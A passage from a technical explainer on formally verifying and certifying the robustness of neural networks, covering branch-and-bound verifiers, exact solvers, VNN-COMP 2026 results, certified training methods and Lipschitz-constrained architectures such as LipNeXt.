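| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |

The three cases cover the whole set, so the input is certified, and the bound of 0.5 is exact. Two neurons have four combinations, but three cases were enough because the first case needed no further split.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds a case, drops it if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits it and bounds the resulting cases. An attack usually runs first, and if it finds a counterexample, the search ends. The method is complete for a ReLU network because after enough splits no unstable neurons remain. The network is then linear within each case, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, so the running time depends heavily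 on how early the verifier can drop cases.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes, and recomputing the linear bounds in each certifies a margin of at least 0.1. This works well for networks with few inputs. For a photograph with 3,072 colour values, halving the range of one value barely tightens the bounds.

Fixing the sign of a neuron's input also excludes part of the perturbation set, and the verifier should use this to tighten the bound. Suppose it is computing an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The maximum over the whole box is 3, at (1, 1), but that point is outside the case. The verifier can instead subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression, for any β ≥ 0. This term is never positive within the case, so subtracting it never lowers the expression there, and the maximum of the new expression over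 the whole box is still a valid upper bound for the case. That maximum is |2 − β| + |1 − β|, which is 3 when β = 0 and falls to 1 when β = 1. The true maximum for the case is also 1, at (1, −1).

β-CROWN, also from 2021, attaches such a multiplier to every split and adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes. Graphics processors can then bound thousands of cases in parallel without calling a linear-program solver.

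### Exact solvers and the hardness of the problem

Exact verification is older than these fast bounds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) built a verifier on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps every equation satisfied while it moves out-of-range variables back within their limits. Reluplex stores each neuron's input a and output h as separate variables, lets h differ from ReLU(a) temporarily, and repairs the mismatched pairs one at a time. If it has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough, because the tighter limits then settled all the others.

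The team tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. One property required the score for the "clear of conflict" advice to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the networks in a total of 394,517 seconds, or about 110 hours, and timed out on the other four.

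Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each neuron a switch b that must be 0 or 1, and describes ReLU with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a + M(1 − b), and h ≤ Mb,

where M is a constant at least as large as any value that |a| can take. When b = 1 they force h = a, and when b = 0 they force h = 0. A general-purpose solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, computes a bound, and then branches on the switches.

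A larger M gives a looser bound. Adding the last two inequalities eliminates b and leaves h ≤ a/2 + M/2. With M = 2, the smallest value allowed in the example, this is the upper line of the triangle, and the first bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3. With M = 100, it is 101. Katz and colleagues used a very large M when they gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi solved three quickly and reached the four-hour limit on each of the other five, while Reluplex solved each of the eight in 93 seconds or less. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, whose exact figure for MNIST appeared above, tightened the limits on every neuron before solving.

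No exact method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a famously hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network. An instance has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. For the example clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))), which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum over n clauses is n exactly when all of them are true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

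The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof also has to force each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The condition Katz and colleagues gave for this doesn't work, because every input from 0 to 1 satisfies it. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ does work. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer. The theorem is still true, but it covers only the worst case and doesn't show how long a particular network will take.

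### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), by Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and co-workers, found that relaxing each neuron as tightly as possible did little to close the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Many researchers had hoped that better relaxations would close it, since exact methods were slow. The paper showed that the existing linear methods, including CROWN and the dual bound of Wong and Kolter, all belong to one framework, which relaxes each neuron separately. Salman and his co-workers then solved the best relaxation in this framework exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

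The two-neuron example has the same barrier. At x = (1, 0), both a₁ and a₂ are 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The relaxed network can therefore reach a sum of 3, so no method that describes the neurons only by their separate triangles can prove an upper bound below 3.

Describing both neurons together removes the problem. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) of the box, and 0 at the other two. Because the sum is a convex function of the inputs, it can't rise above the plane through those four values, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which is one less than the bound from the separate triangles. The new bound is at most 2 over the box, which certifies the case c = 2.5 without any splitting. Later in 2019, Singh and co-workers proposed relaxations of this kind for small groups of neurons in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*.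 Choosing useful groups is difficult, since a network with 10,000 unstable neurons has about 50 million pairs.

A cutting plane is an inequality, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, that removes points the relaxation allows but the network can never reach. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver to the fast bounds, and BICCOS (2024) derives its own from cases that branch and bound has already settled. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares them on standard test networks. For a small MNIST network with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, certified accuracy was 71.0% with β-CROWN, 71.5% with GCP-CROWN and 76.0% with BICCOS, close to the upper bound of 76.5%. For a larger CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255, the three figures were 47.0%, 49.5% and 51.0%, but the upper bound was 65.0%, so BICCOS left about one image in seven undecided.

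### Shortening the search

A linear bound that fails to certify a whole box often still certifies part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* uses this information, which earlier verifiers discarded. With c = 2.5, the linear bound on the margin in the example is 0.5 − x₁. It is negative at x₁ = 1, but it proves the margin positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the box to the inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. There a₁ and a₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, the triangles are smaller, and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The margin on these inputs is therefore at least 0.1, so the whole box is certified without a split.

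This version, relaxed clipping, keeps the remaining region a box and takes very little computation. Complete clipping, a second version, uses the failed bounds and the splits as constraints to tighten the limits on individual neurons, with multipliers like β above. For a single constraint, Zhou and colleagues show that one can find the best β exactly by checking the values at which one of the coefficients becomes zero, which were 1 and 2 in the earlier example. For several constraints, their program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi at similar accuracy.

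On a benchmark about the stability of flight controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer, and the number of instances proved stayed at 40. On another benchmark, the number of cases halved but the running time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The clearest gain came on a harder problem with a simulated drone, which the same verifier finished in 22 hours with complete clipping but could not finish in three days without clipping.

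The order of the splits matters too, because a poor early choice doubles the work without making either half easier. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, usually tries one split on each of several promising neurons and picks the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries two successive splits, but only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work. In its version for Marabou, another verifier, a split also scores higher if it settles similar numbers of other neurons in each half. A split that settles five in each half scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

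The best result was in Marabou, which solved 47 instances of one benchmark instead of 30. At four of the five other depths the team tried, it solved only 36. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN was 15% to 24% faster on the cases that needed branch and bound, and it solved two more instances across six networks.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main public comparison of verification tools is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance consists of a network and a property to prove or refute. The organisers run each tool on rented machines of equal cost and set a time limit for every instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

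| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The score therefore measures how well a tool did relative to the other tools. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but nearly a third of them came from a single benchmark of very small networks.

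α,β-CROWN had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues. Second place in 2025 had gone to NeuralSAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. In 2026 it went to a newcomer that was largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known methods, including intervals, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch and bound for graphics processors.

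SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the proofs therefore needed more than a single pass of linear bounds, partly because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could verify easily.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks took Reluplex days but is now routine. Three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware accounts for some of this, but nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, correctly settled 183. In another benchmark, 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables were turned into networks in the way described above. Four tools solved every one, so the worst-case theorem mattered little for formulas of that size.

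Results for α,β-CROWN on some of the other benchmarks show where the difficulty lies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per instance | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
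| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

### What remains out of reach

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends heavily on the size of the perturbation set. When Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network in 2017, proving it robust around one input took 6 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for a radius of 0.1. Some of the VGGNet-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change. Similarly, the best tools solved 99 of 100 instances of a benchmark on camera movement,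 in which the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

How tight the bounds are also depends on the architecture. A transformer multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Linear bounds on these operations are looser than those on ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, with simplified normalisation, and they classify about 60% of clean images correctly. The ℓ∞ limit was only 1/255, which is one level of an 8-bit pixel value.

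One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had left out the images on which an attack succeeded, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof on these instances, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. ACT's result also accounts for most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN missed. No tool proved any property of the binary traffic-sign networks. These networks are difficult because their neurons' outputs jump between −1 and 1 at zero, and no straight line follows a jump closely.

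Verification can run out of time even on conventional image classifiers trained to be certifiable. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 5% ended without an answer, but the share was 14.33% for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%. A narrower version had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of its runs unresolved. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, the figures would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrower one, so it is not yet known which is more robust.

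The 2026 competition used sixty of these instances as a benchmark, with an average time limit of six minutes each. α,β-CROWN solved 38, and no other tool solved more than 33.

The regular track's safeNLP benchmark contains language classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Each takes a list of 30 numbers that represents a sentence and assigns the sentence to one of two classes. Several tools solved all or nearly all of the 1,080 instances, but the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that converts the sentence into numbers.

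## Training and designing networks that can be certified

Training a network to resist attacks does not by itself make it certifiable, because such training, like ordinary training, does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, applied adversarial training to a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, which kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a second network, trained against changes of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack was 41.62% and certified accuracy was zero.

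How tight the bounds are depends on the network's weights. The two-neuron network from the previous section had a smallest margin of c − 2, but interval bounds proved only c − 4. A network with the margin c − ReLU(2x₁) has the same true minimum over the same inputs, and interval bounds prove it exactly, because with only one neuron there is no shared dependence on x₁ for them to ignore. The two networks compute different functions and are equally robust on this set, but the second is much easier to certify.

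There are two main ways to get a network that can be certified. One is certified training, which includes the verifier's bound in the training loss. The other is to restrict the layers so that the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs, has a known limit before training starts.

### Training on the interval bound

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a labelled example. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which can be written as

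loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−zⱼ)),

where zⱼ is the correct class's lead over wrong class j, and the sum runs over all the wrong classes. With three classes and leads of 2 and 3, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³), or about 0.17.

Robust training aims to minimise the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Computing this worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use a substitute. Suppose an attack on the same image reduces the leads to 1 and 2.5. The loss is then 0.37, a lower bound on the worst-case loss because a stronger attack might raise the loss further. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound.

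Interval bounds give an upper bound on the loss instead. If they show that the leads are at least −1 and 1 respectively, putting those values into the formula gives 1.41, and the loss can't exceed that anywhere in the set. If training brings this upper bound below ln 2, about 0.69, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every lead is positive throughout the set and the interval bounds alone certify the image.

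Sven Gowal and co-workers introduced training on the interval loss. An untrained network's intervals are so wide at the full perturbation size ε that training becomes unstable, so they raised ε gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the schedule that most researchers now use. Training starts with at most a few epochs on the ordinary loss. Then ε rises from 0, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Small initial weights keep the intervals from growing too wide early in training, so the ramp can be shorter.

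Gowal's method also shifted the weight gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss as ε rose. Later researchers dropped this shift as unnecessary. When Kaulen and colleagues restored and tuned it, the method gave a better combination of certified accuracy and clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

### Why looser bounds train better networks

In practice, networks trained on interval bounds, the loosest of all, usually do better than those trained on tighter relaxations, even though a tighter relaxation gives an upper bound closer to the true worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and co-workers, explains this by how the bounds respond when training changes the weights.

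CROWN's bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a neuron's input a lies between −1 and u, and the margin increases with the neuron's output h. CROWN chooses the lower line that leaves the smaller area between its upper and lower lines, which is h ≥ 0 if u is below 1 and h ≥ a if u is above 1. If a tiny change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on h drops from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradient descent relies on the loss changing smoothly with the weights, and the gradient does not reflect such a jump.

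Jovanović and co-workers found these jumps in CROWN and two other relaxations on a normally trained MNIST network, but found none in interval bounds. DeepZ, which encloses each neuron between two parallel lines, has no jumps either. However, from early in training it is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and it also trains poorly.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a further finding by Yuhao Mao and co-workers that training on interval bounds makes the intervals tighter relative to the network's true behaviour, while training on other bounds does not. Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but training can find a network for which they are less loose. None of this affects verification after training, because the weights are then fixed and a tighter bound can only help.

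### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on intervals alone greatly lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a carefully tuned seven-layer network trained this way reached 69.18% clean accuracy, compared with 88.23% for De Palma's adversarially trained one. Since 2023, the best methods have combined the interval loss with attacks.

SABR, by Mark Müller and co-workers, computes intervals over only part of the perturbation set. It runs an attack, then places a small box around the point the attack finds, moving the box if necessary so that it fits inside the set. Intervals over this box are much narrower than intervals over the whole set. If ε is 2/255 and the box's radius is 0.4 times that, or 0.8/255, its center lies at most 1.2/255 from the original image.

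The resulting loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier issues them after training and checks the whole set of allowed perturbations.

MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

With the losses of 0.37 and 1.41 from the earlier example and α = 0.1, this gives 0.48. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the leads before computing the loss. In all three methods, one setting adjusts training continuously from attacks alone to the full interval loss. De Palma describes this continuous adjustment as crucial to their performance.

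AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with lessons from a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and its weights stay fixed. The student, the network that they want to certify, receives an attacked image and has to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one:

loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on attacked x) + α × interval loss.

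The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term changes the student's weights in the same way as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is ln 8, or about 2.1. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling however large the lead grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, though they do not test this explanation separately.

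The student has to learn from attacked images. In a CIFAR-10 test without the interval loss, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under attack. A student trained to match the teacher only on clean images had 30.72%, while one trained to match it on attacked images had 73.62%.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, but the student matches the inputs to the teacher's last layer, and the matching term includes interval bounds on those inputs. Melis and colleagues compared the two methods directly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher. They ran both methods with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. In De Palma's experiments, CC-Dist did almost as well as AD-CERT.

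### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually compare these methods on three benchmarks, two using CIFAR-10 and one using TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, for ℓ∞ changes of the stated size.

| Method | Source of figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
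|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
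| SortNet | Melis and colleagues, from earlier work | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The first five methods use ReLU networks with seven layers. SortNet has a known Lipschitz constant and belongs to the second approach.

No method is best on every benchmark. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 2/255, though the narrower network that Konstantin Kaulen verified for the 2026 competition reached 66.04%. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT beat every result that Melis and colleagues compared it with, including MTL-IBP's 27.73%, but the retuned MTL-IBP is now about 2.5 points ahead.

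Better tuning has improved results as much as many new methods have. SABR's original publication reported a clean accuracy of 28.85% and a certified accuracy of 20.46% on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and raised SABR's accuracies to 40.61% and 28.86%. A new method may therefore outperform an older one only because it was tuned more carefully.

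The search also showed that a single pair of accuracies leaves out other possible trade-offs. Another SABR setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a clean accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%. Most users would accept this trade, since clean accuracy is 1.81 points higher than for the setting in the table and certified accuracy is only 0.33 points lower.

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. When they chose settings on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Repeating a training run with different random numbers also changes accuracy by up to about half a point, so many of the differences in the table are too small to matter.

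At 8/255, the five ReLU methods are within one point of each other in certified accuracy, and the oldest, training on intervals alone, comes second. A stronger verifier could raise the certified accuracy of CC-Dist networks by at most 1.35 points, from 35.05% to the 36.40% they keep under AutoAttack. Larger gains require a different network. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% suggests that one is possible, although SortNet does much worse on the other two benchmarks.

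### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for input x, and let M be the margin. If the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is at most L, then for every perturbation δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖,

where the double bars denote Euclidean length. The prediction cannot change as long as δ is shorter than

M / (L√2).

To see why, suppose the score of the predicted class falls by t while a rival's score rises by t. The list of score changes then has length √(t² + t²) = t√2, and the lead over the rival shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times that length. No other list of changes of the same length shrinks the lead more. Since the length is at most L‖δ‖, the lead shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The lead was at least M before the change, so it stays positive if ‖δ‖ is below M/(L√2). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42.

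When the input change and L are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by at most L times the size of the change. The top score's lead over the runner-up can therefore shrink by up to twice that amount, so the certified radius is the lead divided by 2L. SortNet's certificates use this formula.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division. The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make such a certificate false.

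Brau and colleagues give an example of why the margin means little without the Lipschitz constant L. They plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its margin could fall by at most √2 per unit. Its certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Although this margin is 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, the network tolerated a change more than three times as large.

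### Layers that preserve length

If one layer enlarges distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together enlarge them by at most L₁ × L₂. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. ReLU never enlarges a distance, so its constant is 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

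This bound is usually far too high after ordinary training. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, and a certified radius based on it is too small by the same factor.

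Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shrink some coordinates too much. The first layer would then leave the first coordinate unchanged and cut the second to a quarter. After ten layers like that, the second coordinate would be about a million times smaller, and the network could hardly use it to tell classes apart.

An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems because it preserves the length of every vector. Its constant is exactly 1, it shrinks nothing, and the product of several orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal. Training has to keep the weights orthogonal while it changes them, and one way to do so uses the matrix exponential. Take any square matrix θ of trainable numbers, and let θᵀ be the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The difference A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows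 and columns gives −A. The layer's weight matrix is

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Swapping rows and columns turns each A in the series into −A, so Wᵀ = exp(−A). Therefore WᵀW = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. The squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv, which equals vᵀv, the squared length of v.

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and −t and t in the other two places, so exp(A) is a rotation by t radians. Gradient descent can change θ freely, and W stays orthogonal at every step. After training, the program can compute W once and store it, so the layer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

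A looser method adds a penalty to the loss to push the weights towards orthogonality. This makes the weights only nearly orthogonal, so the network's Lipschitz constant is not guaranteed to be at most 1.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small table of weights at every position in an image, are harder to constrain. Some methods use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. These methods can make each matrix orthogonal, but every layer then has to transform its input and apply the inverse transform to the result.

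The nonlinear steps can also shorten vectors needlessly. ReLU shortens most vectors because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which takes numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first. This only reorders the numbers, so the vector's length stays the same.

### Training for margin

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 always has a certificate, but Brau and colleagues point out that its certified radii are close to zero without suitable training. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its weights. Orthogonal layers prevent this, so the loss has to encourage larger margins in another way.

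The simplest margin loss for a target radius ε is √2ε − M when the margin M is below √2ε, and zero otherwise. If ε is 0.5, the target margin is 0.71, and a correctly classified image with a margin of 0.3 contributes a loss of 0.41. A smoother version subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a number called the temperature, and then computes cross-entropy. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

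Another method, GloRo, adds a "not certified" class. Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2ε, so the predicted class scores higher than it exactly when the certificate covers radius ε. Training with this class included therefore directly rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. More recent losses reduce the reward for images whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves the network more capacity for other images.

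### LipNeXt and ImageNet

For a long time, Lipschitz networks did poorly on ImageNet, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters with one change to the training procedure and one to the layers.

LipNeXt updates each orthogonal weight matrix W directly instead of computing it from a separate θ. It multiplies W by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix based on the gradient. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the product is too. For the smallest steps, the program uses only the first three terms of the exponential series, which takes much less computation. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, these terms stretch every vector by about one part in ten million. Over a million such steps the error would grow to about 10%, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

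LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single grid of numbers that wraps at the edges preserves all distances only if its table of weights has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the grid, possibly changing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its grids by one position in each of four directions, leaves the others in place, and mixes them all with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

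Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for two ℓ2 radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Trained and certified for 36/255 | Trained and certified for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
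| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The largest gain was at radius 1, where clean accuracy was more than double LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images but had 23 times as many parameters. Increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the layers kept helping, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not.

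Randomized smoothing, which gets its Lipschitz limit by adding noise instead of restricting the layers, has done better at the smaller radius. The ResNet-50 experiment described earlier gave a certified accuracy of 56.08% at a radius of 0.14. But smoothing needs many runs of the network for each image, while LipNeXt needs only one, without sampling.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

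LipNeXt uses ideas from the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, but leaves out attention, its central component. An attention layer replaces each token's list of numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so changing the input changes both the numbers being averaged and their weights.

A small example shows why no fixed limit exists. Let each token be a single number, and let the weight that token xᵢ gives to token xⱼ be proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, it gives far more weight to 10 than to −10, and its output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input.

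With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, changing the first token by 0.01 raises its output from 0 to about 57.5, which is about 5,750 times the change in the input. Larger token values give larger factors, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar flaw. It divides a token's numbers by their spread, so it can greatly enlarge a tiny change when the numbers are nearly equal.

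Researchers have built replacements for transformer components that lack a finite Lipschitz constant. One replaces the dot product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, but the bound on its constant grows with sequence length. LipsFormer replaces every component that lacks a finite constant. According to Brau and colleagues, though, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

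### What generated images add

Lipschitz networks benefit greatly from additional training images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. For the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters, Hu and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Clean | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| With generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
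| Gain | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

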